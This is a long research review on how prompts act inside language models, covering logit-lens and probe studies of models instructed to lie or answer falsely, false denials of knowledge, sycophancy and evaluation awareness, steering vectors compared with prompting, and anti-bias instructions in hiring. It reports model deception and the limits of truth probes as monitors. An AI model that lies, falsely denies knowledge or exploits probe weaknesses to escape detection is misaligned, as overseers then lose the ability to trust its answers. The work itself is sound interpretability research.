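In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave eleven models up to 40 worked examples with consistently wrong labels, such as positive reviews marked "negative", and then a new item to classify. Averaged over 14 datasets, GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, classified 65.5 percent of items correctly after correct examples and 37.4 percent after wrong ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the wrong label the examples implied, so it was following their pattern and not just making random errors.

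Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to measure GPT-J's accuracy at successive layers. Accuracy was similar after correct and wrong examples until about layer 13, where it began to differ. When they removed everything after layer 16, accuracy after wrong examples rose from 37.4 to 47.7 percent. Removing only the late attention heads worked almost as well, while removing only the late MLPs made little difference.

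To find the attention heads responsible, they scored each head by how strongly it attended to the labels of earlier items from the same true class as the new one. Switching off the five highest-scoring heads shrank the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with wrong ones by an average of 38.9 percent, with little loss of accuracy after correct examples. Switching off five random heads barely reduced the gap.

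In these results, a right answer forms in the middle layers and late components override it, which is close to what the restraint view describes. They are stronger evidence than a probe's reading, because the logit lens uses the same readout that produces the model's output. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with the arbitrary labels "A" and "B" on one dataset, answers read from the middle layers were no better than chance after wrong examples. The early answer therefore seems to come from the labels' ordinary meanings, which the model learned in training.

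But the late override explains less than half of the drop in accuracy. Without its late layers, GPT-J reached 64.0 percent after correct examples, so the wrong examples had already lowered its accuracy by 16 points by layer 16, compared with 28 points in the full model. In GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, removing the late layers raised average accuracy after wrong examples by less than one point. Part of a misleading prompt's effect is a change in the earlier computation, which is consistent with the computation view.

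### Instructions to lie

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) had models judge statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" as true or false. They gave each model a prompt to be truthful, a prompt to be deceptive and answer incorrectly, and a neutral prompt. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged 97 percent of simple affirmative statements correctly under the truthful prompt and 10 percent under the deceptive one. Mistral-7B largely failed to follow the deceptive prompt and was still right 92 percent of the time.

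Probes could predict the answer the model was supposed to give under all three prompts, most accurately around layer 14 in Llama. Long and colleagues infer that the model keeps the facts intact and that later layers change which word it outputs, though they acknowledge that probes can't prove this. The probes' success also doesn't show whether the activations under the deceptive prompt hold the truth or only the false answer the model was told to give. Long and colleagues trained a separate set of probes for each prompt, and under the deceptive prompt the instructed answer is the reverse of the truth, so a probe that predicts one predicts the other with its sign flipped.

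They also found an earlier change using a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks an activation down into a sum of many learned features, only a few of them active at once. The deceptive prompt changed these features most in the early-to-middle layers, around 10 to 15 in Llama, while the truthful and neutral prompts produced similar features. This fits the computation view better than a late switch of words.

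A model told to answer true-or-false questions wrongly has to work out the right answers, at least implicitly. It uses them to carry out the instruction, so even a clear reading of the right answers inside the model would not be evidence that it is inclined to give them.

### Deleting features and switching off heads

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used the same deceptive prompt to test whether Gemma-2-9B-Instruct uses the information that a truth probe detects. They listed the features that matter most in the probe and the features that the model's choice between "True" and "False" is most sensitive to. Only about 12 percent of the features were on both lists.

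Deleting features that appeared on both lists reversed the model's answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that mattered only to the probe reversed it on 6 percent, and deleting random features on 1 percent. So part of what the probe reads affects the output, but much of it has little effect.

The deletions didn't make the model more truthful. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy did not rise above its initial 40 percent. This doesn't rule out a suppressed truthful answer, because the experiment removed features that would help carry one. The experiment shows that the model uses the information in these features, but not that the information makes its answers more truthful.

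Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing whether a suppressed answer can return, in *Can LLMs Lie?*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct prompts such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" and switched off the attention heads that contributed most to lying. With 12 of its 1,024 heads off, the model gave wrong answers only about as often as it does when no one asks it to lie. In one example, the intact model described Jeff Bezos as a line cook from New Orleans. With 20 heads off, it correctly described him as the founder of Amazon, although the prompt still asked for made-up answers.

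The model therefore answers truthfully again when something weakens the instruction's effect inside it. But if the attention heads carry the instruction to lie, switching them off is much like deleting that instruction from the prompt. The model may then compute the right answer afresh rather than output one it had already computed.

The timing also suggests that the instruction acts before the answer is settled. Huan and colleagues blocked attention and found that the formatting tokens just before the reply receive information from the subject of the question around layer 10 and from the words about lying around layers 11 and 12. The final position uses the result around layer 13. In the Australian example, the logit lens showed "Sydney" and "Melbourne" as candidates at these formatting tokens. This looks more like a search for a plausible lie than a block on "Canberra", though it is a single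 example.

### Denials of knowledge

A model can write "I do not know the answer" without working the answer out, so the objection that a model must work out the truth in order to lie doesn't apply to false denials of knowledge. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examines replies to questions about hazardous topics, where models often deny knowledge that other tests show they have. Many of the honest and false denials use exactly the same sentence.

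Al Zami and colleagues looked for a difference inside the models. They had Claude Opus write one set of questions that the models could answer and another that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They added the same scripted denials after every question and took the average difference in activations between the two sets. The resulting direction separated false denials from identically worded honest ones on two of four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. Directions built from honest and deceptive role-play mostly followed the wording of a reply.

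The positive results suggest that some models contain a detectable signal of whether they can answer a question even when they output that they can't, but they don't show that the answer itself is present. The false and honest denials also respond to different questions, so part of the signal may come from the questions. Al Zami and colleagues report that a classifier that sees only the text could tell their answerable and unanswerable questions apart with 95 percent accuracy. Its accuracy was 86 percent on a later set of matched pairs, which they used to build a second direction. That direction met all the criteria they had set in advance.

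### When a truth probe measures the expected answer

If a truth probe fails when a model lies, that doesn't prove the prompt has removed the truth from the activations, as Jayabahu (2026) shows in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. In a simple game, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival.

A researcher who trains a probe only on conversations with allies can't tell what it has learned, because the true bit and the expected answer are always the same there. They are always opposite with rivals. Jayabahu scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a random case with a bit of 1 gets a higher score than a random case with a bit of 0. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 is a perfect reversal. For one probe applied to rival conversations,

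AUROC for the true bit + AUROC for the expected answer = 1

When the system prompt told Gemma-2-9B to deceive rivals, Jayabahu's probe scored 0.015 for the truth and therefore 0.985 for the expected answer. With Qwen2.5-14B, the score for the truth was 0.019. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on both models.

The probe could still read the truth, but it may only have been reading a copy of the bit in the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. The probe on Gemma then stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000, whereas it could read a stated bit by layer 4. The instructed model had apparently worked out the true bit. In a repeat run, however, it lied to rivals only 55 percent of the time, so it did not lie reliably.

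Again, the model did not necessarily use the information that a probe could read from its activations. Jayabahu pushed an instructed model's activations at layer 32 by varying amounts along each probe's direction. In rival conversations with a bit of 1, the direction from the probe that ranked the truth correctly varied the share of truthful answers only between 37 and 52 percent, while the direction from the ally-only probe, a worse measure of truth, varied it between 16 and 93 percent.

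*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements did little better than chance when the model changed its answer to agree with a user, or when the prompt asked it to pretend to be dishonest. A probe trained on all the kinds of statement worked well on each. But steering the model along such a general truth direction made its answers slightly worse, while steering along directions specific to one kind of truth improved them.

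These experiments weaken a common argument for the computation view, that a prompt must have erased a fact because a previously trained probe no longer detects it. But they don't establish the restraint view, which is true only if the fact is still influencing the output.

### Passages that contradict learned facts

A prompt can also contradict what a model learned in training without asking it to lie. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that models still drew on learned facts when the task required them to rely on a contradictory passage, and still drew on the passage when told to use only what they had learned. Information that a model is supposed to ignore can thus affect its output, which a probe cannot establish.

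The internal evidence is less clear. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured a "truth vector" for each statement, with and without a relevant passage:

v = (activations before a true response) − (activations before a false response)

In four models, the two vectors were nearly perpendicular in the early layers and came closer together in the middle layers. With passages that contradicted learned facts, the angle between the vectors grew again in the later layers of three models, and it was consistently larger than with passages that agreed with those facts.

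Adarsh and colleagues suggest that contradictory passages leave competing signals active in the later layers. If so, the learned fact is still active, as it would be under the restraint view. But the angle measures only how far the truth vector has turned, and the vector would also turn under the computation view. The contradictory passages were also longer, averaging 82 words compared with 51, which may account for part of the difference.

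Other work finds some components that favor the prompt and others that favor the memorized answer. *CoRect* (2026) describes deep MLP layers that override a passage with a memorized fact, so a late override doesn't always favor the prompt. Earlier researchers had divided attention heads into "context heads" and "memory heads". According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2025 that these heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. A head that appears to suppress a learned answer under one prompt may therefore promote it under another, so switching it off for one prompt doesn't establish what it does in general.

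### Facts that change sides during a conversation

The hardest results for the restraint view come from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" To track what happened as a conversation went on, they added up the probe's scores:

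margin = sum over questions of [score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer]

A positive margin means that factual answers lie further toward the "factual" side than non-factual ones, and a negative margin means the reverse. When the prompt declared an "opposite day" and gave a few examples of reversed answers, the margin became negative. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe was detecting the expected answer, the same ambiguity that Jayabahu describes, so they trained a new probe on data that included opposite-day prompts.

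The new probe still reversed during other conversations, but only on the topic under discussion. The researchers replayed two conversations as if Gemma had written the assistant's side. In one, taken from earlier research, the assistant argued that it was conscious. In the other, which another language model drafted for the study, it endorsed the spiritual power of chakras and finally described itself as a god. Gemma's answers changed along with its activations.

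| Questions | Correct answers with no earlier conversation | After the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General science, consciousness conversation | 99% | 95% |
| General science, chakras conversation | 99% | 95% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |

If the prompt had merely kept the model from expressing an unchanged judgment, the probe's reading should have stayed the same while the answers changed. The reading changed too, which fits the selection view better. When two copies of a model argued for and against being conscious, the representation switched back and forth with the side the model was arguing. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, and a final exchange in which the model criticized its earlier replies partly reversed the change. Lampinen and colleagues think the model takes on a role suggested by the conversation, with no deeper change in its knowledge.

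The probe may still be measuring something other than factuality, such as what the current character would assert. A probe also trained on these conversations might still detect the facts along another direction, as happened in Jayabahu's game. Lampinen and colleagues also took their readings after placing "Yes" or "No" in the text, so the readings can't show why the model chose an answer. In a separate test, they steered the model before it answered. For questions about chakras, the same steering made the model more inclined to answer "yes" in an empty prompt but less inclined to after the conversation. For questions about consciousness, the effect stayed roughly the same.

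*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows how much a direction can depend on the wording used to find it. Noël studied evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model represents that someone is testing it. He placed identical tasks in 36 combinations of wording, each contrasting a test with ordinary use, and compared the resulting directions in ten small models. Directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical, while directions from different wordings had a similarity of only 0.37.

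The wording even determined whether larger models seemed more or less aware of being tested. In the main comparison, of four Qwen2.5 models, differences between the models accounted for 0.8 percent of the variation in scores. These models had at most seven billion weights, and Noël didn't test bans or lies. But anyone who looks for a suppressed answer with a probe from a single prompt faces the same problem, since the probe may miss an answer that is there or respond to the wording instead.

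### Instructions about what to think

Anthropic's experiments with the word "aquariums", described earlier, bear on whether an instruction can change internal activity that the output doesn't need. The difference in activity between telling the model to think about the word and telling it not to usually appeared in the second half of the model's layers and narrowed toward the last ones. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that promising Opus 4.1 a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as a direct instruction.

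This supports the computation view to the extent that an instruction changed activations that had little to do with the required text. It is weaker evidence about suppressed tendencies, because the researchers didn't delete the trace of the word to see whether anything changed.

Another experiment in the study tested a causal effect. The researchers put an out-of-place word such as "bread" in the model's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When they added the vector for "bread" to the activations on the text before the reply, Opus 4.1 more often claimed that the word was intentional. An internal representation can therefore influence a later answer without having produced the earlier word. It is still unknown whether the weak trace left by "don't think about aquariums" has any such influence.

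### An experiment to separate the views

A decisive experiment would have to test both whether the suppressed answer returns and whether the model still uses it. If a model obeys a prompt that bans the word "Paris", a researcher could let the ban act normally in the early and middle layers, then switch off the late attention heads through which it lowers the word's probability. "Paris" should come back if the restraint view is right, but mostly stay suppressed if the computation view is right, because the earlier layers would already have produced a different answer.

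If "Paris" comes back, the late layers may have recalled it again from the question. The researcher would therefore repeat the test after deleting the information about the answer that had built up under the ban before the late heads act. If "Paris" no longer returns, the model was still using the suppressed answer. If it returns just as often, the model is recalling it again. Deleting the same amount of random information would show whether any deletion of that size disrupts the model, and a prompt that mentions "Paris" without forbidding it would separate the effect of the ban from that of the word. Rana's patching can't distinguish the two explanations, because it brings "Paris" in from a run without the ban.

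On the selection view, a ban acts as evidence for one way of responding over another. Weakening the ban by a given amount should therefore multiply the odds of the forbidden answer by a similar factor across questions. With invented numbers, tripling the odds would raise the probability of one forbidden word from 2 percent to about 6 percent and that of another from 20 percent to about 43 percent. Weakening the ban should also bring back other behavior that goes with the unrestricted way of responding, whereas weakening a block on one word should make only that word more likely.

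## How prompting compares with editing activations

Researchers edit activations to find out what a prompt did inside a model, but developers can also use these edits instead of a prompt, for example to make a model more polite or less likely to flatter users. If adding a vector to the activations in the middle of the network has the same effect as an instruction, the instruction may also work through that part of the network, not only at the output.

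### From contrasting prompts to a steering vector

Suppose a developer wants a vector for flattery. The simplest method, difference in means, starts with two system prompts, one telling the model to flatter the user and one telling it to be candid. The model answers the same questions under both prompts while a program records its activations at one layer. The program averages the activations for each prompt and subtracts:

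v = (average activation under the flattering prompt) − (average activation under the candid prompt)

When the model answers a new question without either prompt, the program adds v, scaled by a chosen strength α, to the residual stream at that layer, usually at every token.

For example, if activations had only two coordinates, they might be (5, 2) and (3, 4) under the flattering prompt, which average to (4, 3), and (1, 2) and (1, 4) under the candid prompt, which average to (1, 3). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 0), where the second coordinate cancels out because it varies between questions but not between prompts. With α = 0.5, steering adds half this difference, so an activation of (1, 5) becomes (2.5, 5).

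*Persona Matters* (2026) uses a typical method for building trait vectors. A model answered 20 questions for each trait under opposing system prompts, and a second model graded the answers. The researchers kept the answers that scored at least 50 out of 100 both for showing the trait and for coherence. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) built vectors for 240 traits in much the same way.

A vector made this way is the average effect of switching from one prompt to the other. If it steers the model, the prompts must have changed something in the activations that the model uses. But the model also writes different answers under the two prompts, so a vector averaged over the answers, as in *Persona Matters*, partly reflects the difference between flattering and candid text, regardless of what produced the text. Taking the activations at the last token of the prompt avoids this problem, because the model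 hasn't written anything yet.

A steering vector can also work against a prompt. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a malicious system prompt made Qwen3.6-27B dishonest or dismissive, and the researchers steered the model to restore honesty and compassion. Both scores peaked at about 80 when they steered every token, but honesty peaked at about 50 and compassion at about 65 when they steered only the answer's tokens. They suggest that steering the prompt's tokens weakens the malicious instruction before the model begins to write.

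### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and several kinds of steering on 500 concepts. In the detection task, each method had to distinguish text that contained a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from text that didn't. In the steering task, it had to make Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-2-9B work the concept into answers to ordinary instructions. For prompting, another language model wrote a short prompt about the concept to put before the instruction.

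A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (C), for relevance to the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any of the three is 0

An answer with 2 points each for concept and relevance and 1 for fluency scores 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. A fluent, relevant answer that leaves out the concept scores 0.

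| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting clearly outperformed the steering methods on the steering task, even though the comparison favored them. Each steering method was tested at 14 strengths per concept, and the strength that worked best on half of the instructions was kept, while prompting had only one attempt.

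Difference in means and the linear probe were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the weaker ones for producing them. As with truth probes, the model may not express a concept using the same direction that lets a researcher detect it. The training data may also have hurt difference in means. The examples with the concept were responses to different instructions from the examples without it, so the difference between their average activations could include unrelated features such as topic.

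Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench understated the performance of sparse autoencoders. With a better way of choosing and labeling features, they raised the method's score close to LoRA's, which is still below prompting's.

### Prompts push some tokens harder than others

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, looked for the reason prompting works better. They took answers that a model had written under an instruction, ran the same text through the model without the instruction, and computed the difference at each token i:

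Δ_i = (activation with the instruction) − (activation without it)

Standard steering adds the same αv at every token, but Δ_i, the corresponding change from prompting, can differ between tokens. When Heyman and Vandeputte prompted Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, Δ_i was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. It tended to be large at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could become more or less flattering.

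It is always possible to write a prompt's effect as an addition to activations, just as it is always possible to write it as a change of weights, so this description alone explains little. A more informative test is whether a simple rule can predict the additions on new questions. Heyman and Vandeputte used the rule

h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

where z is the direction of the push, and w and b set its strength according to the token's current activation. They trained these values to bring the edited activations as close as possible to the prompted ones, using only answers in which the prompt had worked. One version of the rule edits a single layer and another edits all of them.

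They tested the rule on three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), adjusting each method's strength until its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. The table gives the average trait score out of 100.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Imitating the prompt, one layer, equal pushes | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
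| Imitating the prompt, one layer, varying pushes | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Imitating the prompt, all layers, equal pushes | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Imitating the prompt, all layers, varying pushes | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying an edit's strength from token to token helps considerably when only one layer is edited, but makes little difference when every layer is. With every layer edited, even edits of constant strength beat prompting on two of the three models. Training on prompted activations and editing every layer therefore seem to matter at least as much as the varying strength that Heyman and Vandeputte emphasize.

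On the AxBench steering task, the all-layer version with varying pushes scored 0.871 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.120 on the larger one, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. HyperSteer, a 2025 method in which a separate network generates a vector for each request, also scored slightly higher than prompting, at 0.742 and 1.091.

Formatting rules were harder to imitate with steering. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7 percent of them when they were in the prompt and 71.9 percent with the best steering method. Prompting also worked better on Phi-3-mini, but steering worked slightly better on Gemma-2-2B and won by a wider margin on Mistral-7B. Some rules contain a number, such as "Include two sections", which a single vector for "sections" can't specify. For several other rules, training hardly brought the edited activations closer to the prompted ones, so these instructions probably don't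 act along a single direction in each layer.

### Steering a single token

A prompt appears in the text once, and the model can use it at later tokens through attention. Standard steering edits the model's activations again at every token. Zhu and Zhu (2026) asked in *One Token Can Be Enough* whether steering could also be applied just once.

They proved that, for one attention head, changing an existing token can have exactly the same effect as adding a prompt token. Let e_n and e_p be the two tokens' attention weights before normalization (the exponentials in the attention formula), and v_n and v_p their values. The head's output is a weighted average, to which the two tokens contribute e_n·v_n + e_p·v_p in the numerator and e_n + e_p in the denominator. A single token makes the same contribution if its weight and value are

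e* = e_n + e_p

v* = (e_n·v_n + e_p·v_p) / (e_n + e_p)

If the existing token has weight 1 and value 4, and the prompt token has weight 3 and value 8, then one token with weight 4 and value 7 can replace both. An edit can produce these numbers if there is a way to change how much attention the token receives without changing its value.

The proof holds the rest of the text fixed. The weights also depend on which position is attending, so an edit designed for one position fits others only approximately. In OLMo 3 7B, the match generally worsened as the prompt got longer. Zhu and Zhu don't claim that the two methods are equivalent when a model writes freely.

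The experiments added ordinary difference-in-means vectors either only at the last token of the prompt or at that token and the next four. They covered four models with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters and five tasks, including refusing harmful requests and being polite. These brief edits often kept much of the control gained by steering every token, and they reduced accuracy on general tests less. In one example, a single edit made the model begin with "Sorry" and then refuse a request for drug synthesis steps.

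The effect of such a short edit could last in two ways. Once the answer begins with "Sorry", a refusal is likely to follow, with or without the edit. Later tokens can also attend to the edited token, as they would to a prompt. Zhu and Zhu's experiments don't separate these explanations, though the first seems less likely for another of their results, in which an edit before a long stretch of mathematical reasoning affected the format of the final answer.

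On the same task, prompting worked well when it asked for the final answer in a box, which is how models usually present mathematical answers. Steering worked better than prompting when the instruction was to give the answer in plain text, which in effect banned the box. Zhu and Zhu suggest that prompts are less effective against a model's preferred format. This fits the restraint view that learned inclinations persist under an instruction. A better-worded prompt might have narrowed the gap.

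### Predicting a trait before the answer

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic automated the construction of steering vectors for character traits, which they called persona vectors. As Heyman and Vandeputte describe the procedure, it generates five instructions that encourage a trait, five that discourage it, and 40 questions, half for building the vector and half for testing it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists monitoring as another use of these vectors. A developer can measure how far an activation h points along a trait's vector v:

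projection = h · v / ‖v‖

Measuring activations at the last token of the prompt could reveal that the model is about to flatter the user. How well this works depends on whether different prompts that elicit the same trait move activations in the same direction.

Results are mixed on whether persona vectors can predict how a prompt will affect a model's behavior. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used system prompts that expressed traits at five levels of intensity, and found that scores based on persona vectors rose roughly linearly with the level. This suggests that the scores reflect the traits expressed in the prompt, but the regression didn't compare them with the model's later behavior. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), prompts that encouraged altruism led to answers that another model judged more altruistic and that had larger projections onto an altruism vector. Those projections were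 computed from the answers, so they couldn't be used to predict the behavior in advance.

*Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) found a much weaker connection. Persona prompts changed an empathy score by as much as 0.74, with a cynical persona lowering it most, but no persona moved the projection onto the empathy vector by more than 0.055. On Llama and Mistral, adding the vector changed the score and the projection together. A prompt can evidently make the model less empathetic without moving its activations far along the vector researchers would use for the same purpose. A developer who monitored only that vector would have missed most of the cynical prompt's effect.

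### Lost fluency

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the two Gemma models from AxBench. The results below are for the smaller model and show changes from the scores of its ordinary answers, on scales of 0 to 2. The second row is Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer method with varying pushes.

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
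|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Imitating the prompt, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Yang and colleagues also averaged eleven side effects, including losses in mathematics, factual knowledge and resistance to harmful requests. Some steering methods expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but none did so on either model without larger side effects on average. Steering is therefore still useful to a developer who will accept them.

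Stronger edits to activations reduce fluency more. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, steered Llama-3.1-8B toward emotions such as anger and joy. A strong steering vector applied at every layer produced the intended emotion in 92 percent of open-ended answers, compared with 87 percent for the best prompt. But average fluency fell from 5.0 out of 5 without steering to 2.4 with the vector and 4.6 with the prompt.

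Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) found in *Beyond Multiple Choice* that as they edited activations more strongly, models writing summaries first invented facts that suited the requested tone, then repeated words associated with it. Prompting had a negligible effect on the summaries' quality but gave weaker control in small models.

Combining a prompt with moderate steering worked best. With a prompt, a steering strength of only 0.5 shifted the sentiment of a Gemma 12B summary as far as a strength of about 1.5 did without one. We would expect such a gain under Bigelow and colleagues' belief model, in which the effects of examples and steering add up.

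*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss of quality from editing activations to the activations leaving the region from which a model can write coherent text. This would help explain prompting's advantage, since a prompt produces activations through the model's own computation, while an edit can push them to values that no ordinary text would produce.

### Unreliable directions

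A steering vector can also capture the wrong feature of the examples used to build it. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) built vectors from examples of ten concepts, then rebuilt them with about 90 percent of the examples drawn from one group of topics. The average steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The new vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the direction for that topic group, so they mostly steered toward the topic.

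Their remedy finds directions along which activations vary a lot for the target concept but little for many other concepts, and it removes everything else from the vector. With the same skewed examples, the score was 0.543.

On Gemma-2-9B, this activation-editing method beat prompting at expressing emotions (89.4 versus 76.7 out of 100) and at giving truthful, informative answers (92.2 versus 71.9), but scored lower on AxBench (0.84 versus 1.03). Xenos and colleagues tuned the vectors for each concept but prompted the model with a short standard instruction, so a carefully written prompt might do better.

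Even a steering vector that works on average can have no effect on some inputs, or the opposite effect to the one intended. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviors and found that steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. Braun also built vectors from seven types of prompt, and the vectors for the same behavior pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Several vectors can therefore produce the same behavior, and one that works may not be the one a given prompt relies on.

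### What a matching edit establishes

Heyman and Vandeputte provide the best evidence here that prompting and steering can work alike, because they compared activations as well as behavior. In Llama-3.2-3B, editing every layer for sycophancy produced activations that were closer to the prompted ones, from layer 10 onward, than those produced by a reworded version of the same instruction. But an ordinary edit at one layer left that layer's activations further from the prompted ones than no edit did, although the gap narrowed in later layers.

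A match this close is further evidence against the crudest form of the restraint view, that a prompt only filters finished words. But a vector added in the middle layers could trigger a later mechanism that suppresses an answer, so we can't tell from its success whether the model still forms the unwanted answer. Most of these experiments also made a model do something new rather than stop doing something it already does, which is what a ban requires.

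Prompting and editing activations can produce similar behavior on one test and different behavior on another. In Banayeeanzade and colleagues' experiments, one vector produced the intended emotion in 73 percent of open-ended answers, about as often as a simple prompt (75 percent). When the model had to choose its current emotion from a list, it picked the intended one every time with the prompt but only 2 percent of the time with the vector.

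A prompt and a vector that have the same effect at first may not be equally durable. Later text can outweigh a prompt, whereas a program can keep adding a vector at every token. Xenos and colleagues compared the two methods in 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B. The share of replies that were both fluent and on the requested concept fell from 91 to 71 percent with a system prompt and from 93 to 80 percent with their vector. With an ordinary difference-in-means vector, it fell from 36 to 10 percent as the model began to repeat itself.

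Prompting transferred to other languages better than steering did. Yang and colleagues trained steering methods on English examples, then gave Gemma-2-2B instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Prompting kept all of its improvement in the overall score, Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer method kept 92 percent, and difference in means kept 46 percent.

Suppressing a concept is closer to a ban. Zhengxuan Wu's blog post *On representation steering* (2025) reports that, on this task, a trained steering method called RePS withstood attacks in the user's text that defeated instructions in the prompt.

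## Whether a prompted rule holds when the situation changes

A developer tests a rule on a limited set of prompts and then relies on it everywhere else. Later prompts may contain untested details, a long conversation, or a goal that the model can reach only by breaking the rule. If the rule works in testing but fails under one of these changes, the model's old tendency may still be in place, but the failure could also have other causes.

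### Anti-bias instructions in hiring

Hiring makes a good test because a researcher can change only the candidate's name on a résumé and see whether the decision changes. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave eight models up to 120 real résumés from information technology and asked whether to interview each candidate. Names and pronouns presented each candidate as a Black or White man or woman. The race gap is the percentage of Black candidates the model would interview minus the same percentage for White candidates.

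Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another forbade discrimination for or against any group and warned of legal consequences. A third told the model to check whether a requirement the candidate didn't meet was necessary or an arbitrary filter that might exclude protected groups. The longest explained that favoring candidates by race is wrong, whichever race benefits.

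There was good reason to expect these instructions to work. In 2023, Anthropic found that adding a statement that discrimination is illegal nearly eliminated discrimination in short, invented decision scenarios. Karvonen and Marks got a similar result with a simple prompt that gave few details about the job. Averaged over the four instructions, the race gap was below 2 points in every model they tested this way. Single instructions sometimes left a larger gap, such as 5.1 points in Mistral Small 24B with the longest one.

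They then added the employer's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral's average race gap rose to 11.6 points, and to 14.9 with one of the instructions. Every substantial gap favored Black candidates over White ones or women over men. The table gives averages for two commercial models, including versions in which the model wrote brief reasoning before answering or had a strict quota that told it to accept only the top 10 percent.

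| Prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash: interview rate | Race gap | GPT-4o: interview rate | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 80% | 0.5 | 75% | 1.1 |
| Meta's details | 49% | 8.4 | 59% | 6.6 |
| Meta's details, reasoning first | 87% | 0.1 | 80% | 3.8 |
| Meta's details, reasoning first, quota | 47% | 7.3 | 20% | 4.6 |

Karvonen and Marks conclude that bias depends on unpredictable interactions between parts of the prompt. But there is a pattern in these numbers that they don't discuss: the gap is largest when the model is selective. If a model accepts nearly everyone, it has little opportunity to prefer one group. Suppose a name adds a fixed amount δ to the log-odds of an interview. At an interview rate p, the gap is then roughly

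gap ≈ δ · p · (1 − p)

Mistral's interview rate was 87 percent with the simple prompt and 40 percent with Meta's details. If p is the interview rate, p(1 − p) rises from 0.11 to 0.24, so the same preference would produce a gap about twice as large. The actual gap grew sixfold. This rough calculation treats all résumés alike, but it suggests that the simple test understated the preference and that the added details also strengthened it.

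When Karvonen and Marks removed all phrases praising diversity from the Meta careers page text for the commercial models, the gaps stayed about the same size. This suggests that those phrases don't explain the added effect in these models.

### Setting race and gender to a neutral value

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias by editing the model's activations so that they carried the same value for race and gender for every candidate. Most steering instead pushes a model toward a behavior.

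They took short synthetic texts about people from two groups and averaged the model's activations at each layer, which gives r₊ for one group and r₋ for the other. The difference between the averages, divided coordinate by coordinate by the activations' standard deviation σ, gives a direction:

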